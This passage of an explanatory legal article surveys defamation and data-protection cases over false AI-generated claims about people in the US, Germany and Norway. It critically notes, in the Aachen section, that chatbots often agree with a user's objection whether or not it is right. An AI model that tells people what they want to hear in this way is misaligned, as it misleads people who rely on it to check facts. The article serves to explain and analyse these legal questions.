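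It also takes only a small share of the audience to make someone's life unbearable. If one viewer in a thousand sends a hostile message, a post with a million viewers produces a thousand messages. Even if a correction reached 900,000 of those viewers in time, the rest would still send about a hundred. Most would be insults, but the person receiving them can't easily tell which ones to take seriously. In Hill's case, the police moved him before finding out.

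### When chatbots correct false claims

Grok sometimes contradicts popular falsehoods, including those of its owner, Elon Musk. In 2026 Musk posted that Hitler was a socialist and that all socialists were therefore Hitler. The post reached 111 million views, and Grok publicly corrected it, the electric-vehicle news site Electrek reported. The post also received a Community Note. A chatbot that replies immediately in the same thread could, in principle, remove the delay in the illustration above.

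Hitler's politics are the subject of thousands of books and articles, so the model's training text and the pages it retrieves are likely to be right. On the first night of the Nowak rumor, there were no articles about whether Christi Hill had been at the scene, only posts that said she had. By Thursday she had made a statement and there was a good deal of press coverage, and Grok got the answer right, probably because it had better material to repeat. If so, it will tend to correct false claims about private people only after someone else has, which is too late to help them much.

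Anyone who checked Hill's employment would have found that she had left the police twenty months before the murder, which could have stopped the error earlier. The people who asked Grok presumably thought it had done this kind of checking.

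## Defamation claims against AI companies in the United States

In the United States, a person can sue an AI company for defamation if its chatbot falsely accuses them. The law professor Eugene Volokh had counted nine such suits by June 2026 (*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy). In 2025, OpenAI won one of the earliest without a trial. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let another suit, against Google, go forward.

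### What the plaintiff must prove

A plaintiff must show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to someone else, was at fault in doing so, and harmed their reputation. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes in *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) that falsity is often easy to prove against a chatbot, because the conviction or lawsuit it describes plainly does not exist.

Defamation claims are more open to dispute when an AI summary exaggerates a real document. Sergii Grybniak sued Google and X over AI answers stating that a federal court had held him responsible for fraud. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused him of fraud in a sale of crypto tokens. A court found that he had failed to register the sale, but he settled the remaining claims without admitting or denying them. Volokh reads the record as showing that no court ever found fraud, and says newspapers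 often face such claims.

The statement must also be one of fact rather than a joke or fiction. AI companies argue that their answers are not statements of fact because they come with warnings about mistakes, so a reasonable reader would treat them as a starting point and check them.

Proving that a statement is about the plaintiff can be harder when the software has merged two people. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft after its Bing search engine combined his biography with the crimes of a convicted man with almost the same name. Each detail was true of one of the men, but the summary used Battle's professional nickname, "The Aerospace Professor", and linked the other man's conviction to him with the word "however". In October 2024 the court sent the case to arbitration, a private process that may never produce a public ruling. An invented face with no name attached would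 be even harder to sue over, because it depicts no real person and a man who resembles it would have to prove that viewers reasonably took it to be him.

Defamation law requires "publication", meaning that the statement reached at least one person other than the plaintiff. People who discover a false claim by typing in their own name still need evidence that someone else saw it.

### Who can be at fault when nobody wrote the words

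Fault is the hardest element of defamation to apply to a chatbot. It depends on what people knew or how carefully they acted, and nobody at the company wrote the false statement or read it before the user did.

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court restated the rule that public figures who sue an organization must eventually prove that the particular employees responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. At a newspaper, those employees are usually a reporter and an editor. At an AI company, courts may look at the people who designed, trained or released the model, or at those who failed to correct it after a complaint, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*.

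The model's designers know that it will sometimes make false statements about people, but they can't predict which people or what it will write. An employee who has read a complaint knows that a particular claim about a particular person is disputed and can find out whether it is false.

A complaint is also stronger evidence of fault against a chatbot's operator than against a newspaper. According to Quinn Emanuel, courts normally judge fault at the moment of publication. Some courts treat a newspaper's refusal to correct an article as evidence of fault, but the reporter may still have believed the story when it ran. A chatbot writes a new answer to each question, so a complaint about one answer can alert the company to the error before the chatbot writes the next.

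### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows on gun rights. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and asked for a summary. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open the link and had no information from the period when the lawsuit was filed. Riehl kept trying, and it produced a summary that falsely accused Walters of embezzlement. Riehl had the real complaint and worked out within about ninety minutes that the summary was wrong.

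Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. On May 19, 2025, the court granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. The judge gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own.

One issue was whether ChatGPT's answer could be "reasonably understood as describing actual facts about the plaintiff", which is the test under Georgia law according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have believed the summary without verifying it, because that reader knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things, had just seen several warnings and could check the original document. According to the lawyer Yaron Dori, the judge also cited expert testimony that Riehl's prompting techniques and his decision to ignore the warnings had contributed to the false answer.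 The judge added that Riehl himself had not believed the answer.

This reasoning depends heavily on Riehl's circumstances. A landlord who asks a chatbot about an applicant probably has no original document to check the answer against and may never have noticed the software inventing something.

The claim also failed for lack of fault. Even to prove negligence, the easier standard, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered none. OpenAI's expert called the company's efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading", and Walters did not rebut him. Walters argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would hallucinate. The judge answered that this would be strict liability, meaning liability regardless of care, and that no developer could then operate a language model without paying for every mistake.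 The judge also held that Walters was a public figure who had to prove actual malice, but nobody at OpenAI could have known that the answer Riehl received would probably be false.

The court's last reason for ruling against Walters was that he could not recover damages. He conceded under oath that he had suffered no actual harm. He could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. The court also could not presume harm, because he had admitted there was none and had not proved actual malice.

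In his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman was scathing about the suit and thought it too weak to teach much. He noted, however, that if warnings about hallucination are enough to defeat a claim, all suits of this kind will fail. He also wrote that the judge's reliance on industry practice favors OpenAI over smaller companies, because OpenAI is large enough to set the standard by which a court would judge it. Nataly Tedone, a lawyer writing for the media law blog Inforrm (2026), doubts that the point about readers will last, because the more people rely on AI answers in daily life and work, the harder it becomes to say that a reasonable person would not believe them.

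### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 outputs from its AI tools, dated between August 14 and October 17. Most accused him of crimes or sexual misconduct. Starbuck says they are all fabricated, and Google has not argued that any of them is true.

Google moved to dismiss the case before either side had gathered evidence, and Adams denied the motion in full on July 24, 2026. At that stage, a judge has to accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and draw reasonable inferences in his favor. In Delaware, the case can then proceed if the plaintiff could conceivably win. Federal courts require a plausible claim, which is a somewhat harder standard to meet.

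On publication, Google objected that Starbuck had not said who received the outputs or in what circumstances. Starbuck had alleged that his children and colleagues saw them, and that two unnamed people had approached him after reading false claims from a Google AI tool. He also relied on an output from Google's own AI, according to which it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users.

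Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to believe this answer, although his whole case is that the AI makes things up about him. Adams had to decide only whether the number could possibly be right, and she held that it could. The answer is very weak evidence, because a chatbot does not normally have a record of its conversations with other people. Google's server logs would be far better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant records. His lawyer conceded that the two unnamed people would also have to be identified and questioned under oath.

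Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams noted that the Georgia judge had ruled with evidence of how Riehl used ChatGPT, and she had no such evidence in her case. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that the reader believed the statement.

Google argued that its disclaimers stopped any reasonable person from relying on the outputs and disproved malice. It asked Adams to accept their wording without formal proof. She declined because nothing before her showed which disclaimer appeared, how prominent it was, or whether the people who read about Starbuck saw it. Google can raise the argument again with evidence. In September 2026 the federal judge Thomas Durkin took a similar view in James Keene's suit over AI Overviews, according to Bot Mutiny. Google had pointed to a notice that AI "may include mistakes", and Durkin found that the parties disputed whether it had appeared.

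Both sides treated Starbuck as a public figure for the motion, so he had to allege actual malice. His best evidence of it is two letters that Google's legal department received on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 outputs. Neither side gave the letters to the court, but Adams reasoned that they might have listed the same false claims and reached the people responsible for the AI's outputs, who might then have done nothing. Google replied that its engineers, not its lawyers, control those outputs. Adams declined to assume this because running such a system is a team effort.

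The dates could matter to a jury. The earliest outputs came two days after the second letter, which is little time to fix anything, but the last came more than nine weeks after it. The content of the letters could matter even more. If they complained about one invented crime and the software then generated a different one, Google could say that it did not know about the new accusation.

Starbuck also relied on older complaints about Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, that he had posted on X in 2023 and 2024. Adams allowed them as possible evidence because Google had since combined Bard with Gemini. Starbuck is not seeking damages for Bard's false statements, although a Claims Journal article described the ruling as being about them.

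Starbuck alleges that Google's AI told him it had been deliberately biased to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert 2026) is about using such statements to prove actual malice. Adams called the theory sensational but would not disregard it before discovery. It will probably look weaker afterward, because a chatbot's account of itself is as poor evidence here as Grok's explanation was in the Hill case. Google also argues that Starbuck's questions steered the AI toward this answer.

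Adams also found that Starbuck had alleged enough harm. Google wanted the court to apply the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, because it does not let courts presume damages. Adams did not need to choose between the two states' laws, since emotional distress counts as harm in Tennessee and Starbuck had described fears of an attack on his family.

The ruling concerns only the pleadings and does not find Google liable. Google had assumed, for the motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams expressly took no position on whether it can. Starbuck still has to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. The judge in *Walters* found no such evidence in that case.

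Starbuck previously sued Meta after its chatbot falsely linked him to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. That case also relied on repeated complaints. The parties settled in August 2025, and Meta reportedly agreed to hire him to advise on political bias in its AI.

### Wolf River Electric and the suits by private people

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has evidence that Walters did not have. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed that customers were canceling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they had learned from Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. Wolf River alleges that an AI Overview made the false claim and cited sources that did not support it.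 If so, customers read the statement, believed it and took their business elsewhere.

Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* reports that the plaintiffs include four of the company's officers, whom some of the Overviews also named. The plaintiffs claim between $110 million and $210 million, though they have documented cancellations worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

So far, the case has mostly concerned which court should hear it. Wolf River sued in a Minnesota state court in March 2025, and Google moved the case to federal court, which can hear disputes between citizens of different states when more than $75,000 is at stake. On January 9, 2026, a federal judge sent it back because Google had missed the deadline for moving it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). According to Mealey's *Google's Removal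 Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026), Google should have known the amount at stake from an earlier letter in which Wolf River claimed more than $24 million. The return to state court is the latest reported step, and in February 2026 the case was still in its pre-trial phase, with no ruling on whether Google defamed anyone.

A suit by a Utah man named Murray is closer to the situation of most misidentified people. He alleges that an AI Overview falsely accused him of sex crimes and that the accusations appear nowhere else online. In his account, quoted in Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?*, strangers confronted him in shops and gas stations, clients canceled contracts, and his house cleaners stopped coming after their mother heard the accusation. He says that when he told people it was false, many believed Google instead. The case moved to federal court in May 2026.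 It's not yet clear whether a court will treat him as a private person, but nothing in the published account suggests that he sought attention.

Keene's suit may be the best test of how notice affects an AI company's liability. He says he complained to Google three times in 2025, and that the company privately apologized and blamed an unknown error by its AI. One of the later statements in his amended complaint repeats the false claim about a life sentence. Others differ from the original error but describe his past in ways he disputes. Because Keene is considered a public figure on this subject, he has to prove actual malice, and Google's knowledge of the first claim may not show that it knew about the others.

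### Whether Section 230 protects AI-written text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects website operators from liability for content that someone else provided, so a person usually cannot win damages from a social platform for another user's false post. If it covered text written by a chatbot, most defamation suits against AI companies would end immediately.

Volokh argues that Section 230 does not protect AI companies from defamation claims over what their programs write. A company loses the protection when it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful, and in his view a company does so when its program composes a false accusation word by word. He repeated the argument in Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, which discusses the Munich judgment on AI Overviews.

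AI companies may argue that a chatbot only "remixes" what other people have written. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* replies that this argument fails if the false claim did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. It adds that human authors also rearrange words they have seen before, and that has never made someone else the author of a libel.

An article in Reason discusses another possible defense, which would treat the chatbot as a separate speaker because its developer cannot predict each answer. The article points out that the company would then be immune and the victim could not sue a piece of software, so nobody would be liable for the false statement. Volokh considers this a strong reason against immunity, but it is an argument about what the law should do and doesn't settle what Congress wrote.

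Whether Section 230 protects an AI company may depend on the type of error. Murray says that Google's software invented the accusation, and it is hard to name anyone else who provided it. A chatbot that copies a false post word for word looks more like a search engine showing an extract from a page. Many real chatbot answers fall in between. In the hit-and-run example, the software took a user's guess about the baker and presented it as certain. Section 230 is therefore likely to matter most where a chatbot repeats a rumor.

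No court has settled whether Section 230 applies to generative AI. Recent decisions suggest that judges are becoming reluctant to apply it at the start of a case, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). In *Bouck*, a case about advertising on a social media platform, the court allowed the theory that a platform's AI tools can make it a creator of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that this too was a ruling on pleadings and does not bind other courts. Google did not raise Section 230 in its motion in *Starbuck*, although a successful Section 230 defense would have ended the case immediately.

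### Liability after notice and for product design

The first of Volokh's two proposed grounds for holding AI companies liable is notice. If someone alerts a company that its software regularly produces a specific false statement about them, and the company doesn't take prompt and reasonable steps to stop it, a court could find that the company is knowingly spreading a falsehood. That would satisfy the actual malice standard, so even a public figure could win.

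His other proposal would let private persons who can prove actual losses recover if the company designed its product negligently, even if nobody had complained. A court would ask whether a reasonable company would have added some safeguard, as it might ask about a missing guard on a power saw.

Suppose a search company's AI summaries include 100,000 statements a month that a named person has a conviction, and 200 of them are false. Automatically checking the name, age and town against the cited page would cost $1,000 a month and catch 150 of the false statements. If one false statement in fifty causes someone to lose a job or contract worth $20,000, the check would prevent about $60,000 of losses a month, and a company that didn't use it would look careless.

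The same check would also block perhaps 2,000 true statements. An employer or a voter might have had good reason to want that information, but nobody can sue the company for leaving it out. Because liability would make the company pay for false statements without rewarding it for true ones, it might well remove more than the check requires, for example by refusing to discuss any private person's criminal record. This is the best argument that liability would suppress useful speech.

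A notice rule has a similar weakness, because people with real convictions can also write letters calling the reports false. A company that receives thousands of letters may find it cheapest to remove everything they mention. But Volokh's standard requires only reasonable steps, and some complaints are quick to check. An employee could have checked in a few minutes whether the Wikipedia article cited against Keene contained the claim.

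Litigation is expensive even for companies that win. Fuller (2026) notes in *Defamation by AI* that proving or disproving negligence and actual malice often takes costly discovery. A federal appeals court has urged judges to dismiss weak defamation suits early, to give writers and commentators room to make honest mistakes. Google asked for that approach in *Starbuck*, but Adams found no Delaware precedent for a stricter test at the start of a defamation case. In *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), Volokh and Bambauer discuss Delaware's unusually permissive rules and whether such suits could expose AI companies to a wave of costly litigation.

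Harvard law professor John Goldberg reviewed Volokh's original article for JOTWELL, a site where academics recommend legal scholarship. He found most of the analysis persuasive and agreed that AI companies are far more exposed to defamation claims than traditional internet platforms, but he thought the prospects for liability were in some ways less grim than Volokh supposed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"* reprints that last part of the review.

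Under either of Volokh's proposals, a company that investigates complaints and adds inexpensive safeguards could still make mistakes without being liable for them. The judge's objection in *Walters*, that liability for every error would make chatbots impossible to operate, therefore does not defeat either proposal. However, a jury would decide years later which safeguards were reasonable, and a cautious company might not want to take that risk.

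### How a private person's case would differ

Suppose the baker from the hit-and-run example lives in the United States and sues the company that runs the chatbot. As a private person, she would need to prove only negligence in most states. Showing that chatbots make mistakes would not be enough, because the judge in *Walters* rejected that argument under the negligence standard too. She would need an expert to explain what a careful company does when someone asks its chatbot to name a stranger in a blurred video. The expert might say that a careful company tests how often the chatbot names the wrong person, or has it decline such questions. Walters lost on this point because he offered no such evidence, so a plaintiff with a credible expert could get further.

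She could easily prove publication, because the chatbot replied in public. Proving it would be harder for an applicant whom a landlord rejects after a private chat. One reader is legally enough, and the landlord, unlike Riehl, probably believed the answer, but the applicant may never learn of it. The company's logs might show the conversation, but a plaintiff can normally demand them only after filing a suit that survives a motion to dismiss.

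Harm would be easier to prove than it was for Walters, because the baker lost the hotel's order and received threats. The company would still dispute what caused the harm. If the hotel's manager testifies that she canceled after seeing a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, the link is clear. If she saw only a post by the account that wrote "confirmed", the company will say that the user who copied the answer caused the harm.

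Money may be a bigger obstacle than the law. If the baker could prove a loss of $30,000, a lawyer working for a third of that would earn $10,000. Goldman counted at least six lawyers on OpenAI's side in *Walters* and suspected that at least two of them charged over $2,000 an hour. At $2,000 an hour, her lawyer's fee would pay for five hours of one opposing lawyer's time.

If the baker could prove only negligence, her damages would be limited to her actual injury. If she showed the company that the accusation was false and the chatbot then repeated it, she might be able to prove actual malice, which would allow presumed and punitive damages as well. But the hotel canceled because of the chatbot's first answer, which she could not have complained about in advance.

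## Personality and data protection law in Europe

In Germany a person can ask a court to forbid a false statement whether or not the company was at fault, while most American plaintiffs want damages and have to prove fault. People across the European Union (EU) can also demand that a company correct or erase false data about them. Most of the known European rulings on AI statements come from German courts. The most detailed, from Munich, concerns two publishers.

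### The Munich judgment

On January 20, 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing house and the German word for "scam," which autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and falsely described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. A search six days later produced a similar answer, and both answers linked the publisher to companies it had no connection with. Its lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. They filled in the form, but a search on February 10 still returned much the same text.

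On May 28, 2026, a Munich regional court barred Google from repeating most of the claims about the publisher and a subsidiary (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). For each breach, the court can fine Google up to 250,000 euros or detain its managers for up to six months. Any fine would go to the state, so it would put pressure on Google but not compensate the publishers.

The outcome depended on whether the AI Overviews were Google's own statements. German law distinguishes a direct *Störer* (roughly, an "interferer"), who causes a violation of someone's rights, from an indirect one, who contributes to a violation by somebody else. Under a 2018 ruling of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, a search engine that lists links has to act only when someone alerts it to a violation that is obvious at first glance. Google asked for the same treatment, but the Munich judges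 refused because they regarded the AI Overviews as Google's own statements. They gave three reasons.

The judges held Google responsible for the text of the overviews, partly because the overviews had their own wording and structure. They answered the user's question with a yes, listed the features of the supposed scam under a heading and advised readers what to do. None of the linked pages was organized like that. Google had also introduced the software, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

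They gave more weight to the fact that some of the claims did not appear on any linked page. No source connected the publishers with the other companies. The overviews cited a law firm's article first, and it did not mention the publishers.

The judges also thought that victims would otherwise have no remedy. The publishers could not sue the law firm or the other websites, because none of them had made the claims. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would be accountable for a falsehood that takes some work to disprove.

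Google also relied on the 2018 ruling, which spared search engines from checking content partly because nobody could use the internet without them. The judges replied that ordinary links already make the internet usable and that overviews are an extra. Google can also check an overview against the pages behind it without contacting their authors. The judges did not decide whether the duty to check begins only after a complaint, since the publishers had complained twice. A victim therefore cannot yet be sure that Google is liable for a false answer that nobody has reported.

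### Links, opinions and the claims that failed

At the hearing Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can check the links. The judges answered that under press law, a newspaper is liable for a front-page statement that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside reveals the truth. An overview also makes sense on its own, and these two carried no sign that they might be unreliable, so most users had no reason to look further. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

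The Georgia judge in *Walters* reached nearly the opposite conclusion about readers, but the journalist in that case had just seen several warnings. A prominent warning might help Google in a later German case, but it would not overcome the German judges' broader point that someone who makes a false statement is liable for it even if the audience could have checked it.

The phrase "dubious business practices" counted as an opinion, which German law protects even when it is unfounded. Google still lost on this point because the opinion rested on the false link to the other companies. The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual, since an algorithm had produced the opinion and nobody at the company held it. The same reasoning should apply if an overview called the baker from the hit-and-run example "controversial" because of a crash she had nothing to do with.

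The court rejected two of the publishers' requests. The first concerned the overviews' mention of cooperation with a debt collection company. German law makes the speaker prove a factual claim that seriously damages someone's reputation, but the judges did not think that working with a debt collector was damaging enough. The publishers therefore had to prove that the claim was false, and their sworn statement did not cover it. The second request was to ban the claim that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected payments by dubious means. Neither overview contained that claim, and the judges would not forbid a conclusion that some readers may have drawn for themselves.

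The judgment is interim relief, which German courts grant quickly on provisional evidence such as sworn statements, and a full trial could end differently. Google announced on June 12 that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* quotes the company as saying that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not how overviews work in general. The appeal appears to be undecided, since lawyers were still citing the judgment in October 2026 without mentioning a ruling on the appeal. Interim cases cannot be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, so a final answer on personality rights would have to come from a full trial.

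Google also said that the software no longer produced the disputed text, and later overviews did warn users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The judges still saw a risk of repetition, because Google had not signed a binding promise to stop and could not rule out that the claims would return. Their order covers the statements as they appeared in the two overviews. German courts usually extend such orders to later statements with the same core meaning, but it is unclear how well that will work with software that writes a new answer for every search.

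### Other German rulings

Courts in several German cities have dealt with false or disputed AI statements, but under different laws.

| Date | Court | Law applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 10, 2025 | Frankfurt | Competition law | Liability possible, claim dismissed |
| September 23, 2025 | Hamburg | Personality rights | Injunction over a statement by Grok |
| May 12, 2026 | Hamm | Unfair competition | Responsibility accepted, appeal allowed |
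| May 28, 2026 | Munich | Personality rights | Injunction against Google |
| June 1, 2026 | Berlin | Trademark law | Injunction refused |
| September 24, 2026 | Aachen | Personality rights | Injunction against Google |

In the Frankfurt case, a surgeon sued over an AI Overview. PPC Land reports that the court accepted in principle that an objectively wrong overview could unlawfully obstruct a business, but dismissed the claim because the summary was not false. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* explains that the decision lets companies use antitrust law against false AI texts. The concern is that people who read an answer on Google's page no longer click through to the websites. The decision doesn't help a private person, who has no business for Google to obstruct.

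The Hamburg case is closer to the false accusations described in earlier sections because Grok made the statement publicly on X. Grok falsely claimed that Campact, a German campaign group, was financed with public money. The court treated the reply as a statement by xAI, which ran the account that posted it. A German victim whom Grok publicly misidentified as a criminal could cite this decision. But Campact is an organization with its own lawyers and press office, and the claim about it was much milder than an accusation of crime.

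In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno sees the Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich decisions as converging on the same result. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could give the first nationwide answer, though on unfair competition law.

The Berlin decision does not fit that pattern. A perfume company objected that Google's AI features named its brands when users asked for cheap imitations. LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court, held that Google was not using the trademarks itself. The judges reasoned that Google summarized other people's websites, did not steer the content of the answers and only supplied the technical means for presenting it. Four days earlier, the Munich judges had said that only Google could influence the algorithms.

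The rulings conflict partly because the legal tests differ. Using a trademark means using it in one's own commercial communication, and a company can make a statement without doing that. The facts also differed, since the perfume comparisons appeared on the linked websites, while the Munich claims existed nowhere else. The law firm SKW Schwarz treats the two rulings as early guidance on when courts will rule one way or the other.

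The difference could decide a case in which the software accurately repeats a false rumor. The victim could sue the person who started the rumor, so the Munich judges' concern about a missing remedy would be weaker, and Google would probably cite the Berlin ruling. But the Munich ruling also offers the victim some help. A few of the allegations against the publishers may have come from anonymous customer reviews, and the judges held that Google had adopted those allegations by reformulating them and that the reviews did not prove them true.

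### From publishers to private individuals

The Munich claimants were companies, which have a more limited personality right than people do. In September 2026 a court in Aachen applied the same reasoning to an individual. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a doctor who had left his post as a professor and head physician at a university hospital that June. On August 28 a colleague told him about the results of a search for his name and the German word for being released from duties. Google's AI Mode, a part of the search engine that answers questions at length, had falsely attributed another former professor's conviction and employment disputes to him.

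The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and the company replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on September 15 did not help either. On September 24 the court barred Google from repeating three versions of the text. The court quoted the Munich reasoning that an AI search makes new statements of its own, and added that Google had known about this error and actively refused to correct it. The doctor had an order less than four weeks after he learned of the problem. MacIsaac's suit in Canada, also over a merged identity, ended without a ruling after about five months.

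The judges thought Google could easily have checked the complaint by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have revealed the mistake. This is the weakest part of the decision, because chatbots often agree with an objection whether or not it is right. Someone who really had been convicted could get the same result. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich judges proposed, is a better check.

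The order is also less tested than the Munich judgment. Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?* notes that the court issued it without hearing Google, which can still contest it. The doctor had unusually good evidence because the judges happened to know that the criminal case concerned somebody else. A claimant whose judges didn't know this could give the court a sworn statement and a certificate of conduct, an official extract from Germany's criminal register.

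The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, complicates claims by individuals but not by companies. The Munich judges did not apply it because it protects only human beings. It does apply to individuals, and EU law normally takes precedence over national law. In 2020 the Federal Court of Justice held that people who want links removed from search results must rely on the GDPR alone, and Google could argue that the same applies to AI answers. However, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that national law may provide an injunction against future violations, although the GDPR itself does not. That supports the Aachen judges' decision, but no higher court has yet confirmed it for AI answers.

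A victim in Germany may also need to act fast, because courts grant interim injunctions only in urgent cases and can refuse one to someone who waited for months after discovering the statement. An injunction does not bring compensation. To get damages, a German claimant has to show that the company was at least negligent, and courts award money for injured reputation only in serious cases. The baker could probably stop a chatbot from repeating the accusation, but recovering the value of the hotel's order would raise the same questions of fault and causation as in the United States.

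### Accuracy, correction and erasure

The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable living person, and that includes false information. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to process the data. Four provisions matter most to someone whom an AI system has misidentified:

- Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate, and the controller must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay.
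- Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected.
- Article 17 gives them the right to have data erased in certain cases, for example when the processing is unlawful. It does not apply where the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information.
- Article 18 lets them demand that the controller restrict its use of the data while it checks a disputed fact.

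The controller normally has a month to respond and may take two more for complicated requests. Someone who gets no satisfactory answer can complain to a data protection authority free of charge, or go to court. Authorities can fine a company up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People can also claim compensation for distress. The Court of Justice has held that the distress need not reach any particular level of seriousness, but the claimant must prove it.

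How accurate the data must be depends on the purpose of the processing. An AI company could argue that its model is meant to produce plausible text, not facts about individuals. In May 2024 a task force of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, considered this argument in a report on ChatGPT. It found that users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers as factually accurate, including those about people, whatever the purpose of the training. It also concluded that warning users about errors helps with transparency but is not enough to satisfy the accuracy rule.

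The standard of proof is less clear. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that a search engine must remove a link if the person concerned shows that the linked information is manifestly inaccurate. That person must provide the evidence that can reasonably be expected but does not first need to win a court judgment against the website. This test resembles the limit to obvious violations that the Munich judges refused to apply to AI Overviews. A private person who relies on the GDPR could therefore face a harder test than the publishers did, unless courts hold companies to a higher standard for text their own software has written.

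### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian with no public role. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill the third and had received a 21-year sentence. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), the answer also gave his home town and number of sons correctly, and the age difference it gave between two boys was very close to the real one. Anyone who knew the family slightly would have recognized these details and might have believed the rest. Holmen was afraid of what would happen if the answer reached people in his town.

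The complaint does not explain how ChatGPT arrived at the true details. Some may have come from its training text. Others could be coincidence, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and a model inventing a father will often give him two or three children. A reader who noticed the matches could not have known how ChatGPT arrived at them.

Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply that did not address his case. On March 20, 2025, the Vienna privacy organization noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority. Norway applies the GDPR although it is not an EU member. noyb argued that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's accuracy rule because it had not taken every reasonable step to keep false personal data out of ChatGPT's answers. It also cited OpenAI's notice that some output may not accurately reflect real people, and treated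 this as an admission that the model cannot comply with the law.

That last argument goes too far, because the GDPR requires reasonable steps, not perfection. The stronger point is that once Holmen complained, OpenAI knew which answer was false and whom it was about, and a standard reply is hard to describe as a reasonable step.

noyb asked Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the answer and adjust the model so that it no longer produced false results about Holmen. It also requested a temporary restriction on the use of his data and suggested a fine, without naming an amount. noyb acknowledged that ChatGPT had since gained the ability to search the web and might be less likely to repeat the story, though the original conversation was still available.

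OpenAI may not be able to do what noyb asked. In April 2024, noyb had filed a complaint in Austria over a wrong birth date. According to noyb, OpenAI had said in that case that it could block information about the complainant but could not correct individual items. Blocking would address Holmen's main concern, but it would also hide true information about him and about anyone who shares his name.

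Much of the complaint is about which country's authority should decide the case. The authority in the country where a company has its main European base normally leads, and OpenAI opened an office in Dublin in September 2023. noyb directed the complaint at the American company that runs the model, arguing that the Irish office had no real power over the model. Its evidence included a LinkedIn search that found only 22 employees in Dublin, mostly in sales and customer support, though LinkedIn profiles are weak evidence of who makes decisions. If Datatilsynet rejects the argument, Holmen's case would go to the Irish authority, which noyb accuses of inaction.

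More than twenty months after Holmen's complaint, Datatilsynet does not appear to have published a decision on whether ChatGPT's answer was unlawful. The Aachen doctor obtained a ruling nine days after his lawyer's letter.

### Whether a model itself holds personal data

Holmen's request to change the model raises the question of whether a language model itself contains personal data, on which regulators disagree. If it does, people may be able to demand that a company correct or erase that data in the model. Otherwise, those rights apply only to the model's input and output text.

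Hamburg's data protection authority took the second view in a discussion paper in July 2024. Training breaks text into fragments and uses them to adjust billions of numbers. The authority reasoned that none of these numbers stands for a particular person and that the fragments are too short to identify anyone. It concluded that a company that only stores a model is not processing personal data, even if it trained the model unlawfully, but that the company still has to handle people's requests about personal data in the model's answers.

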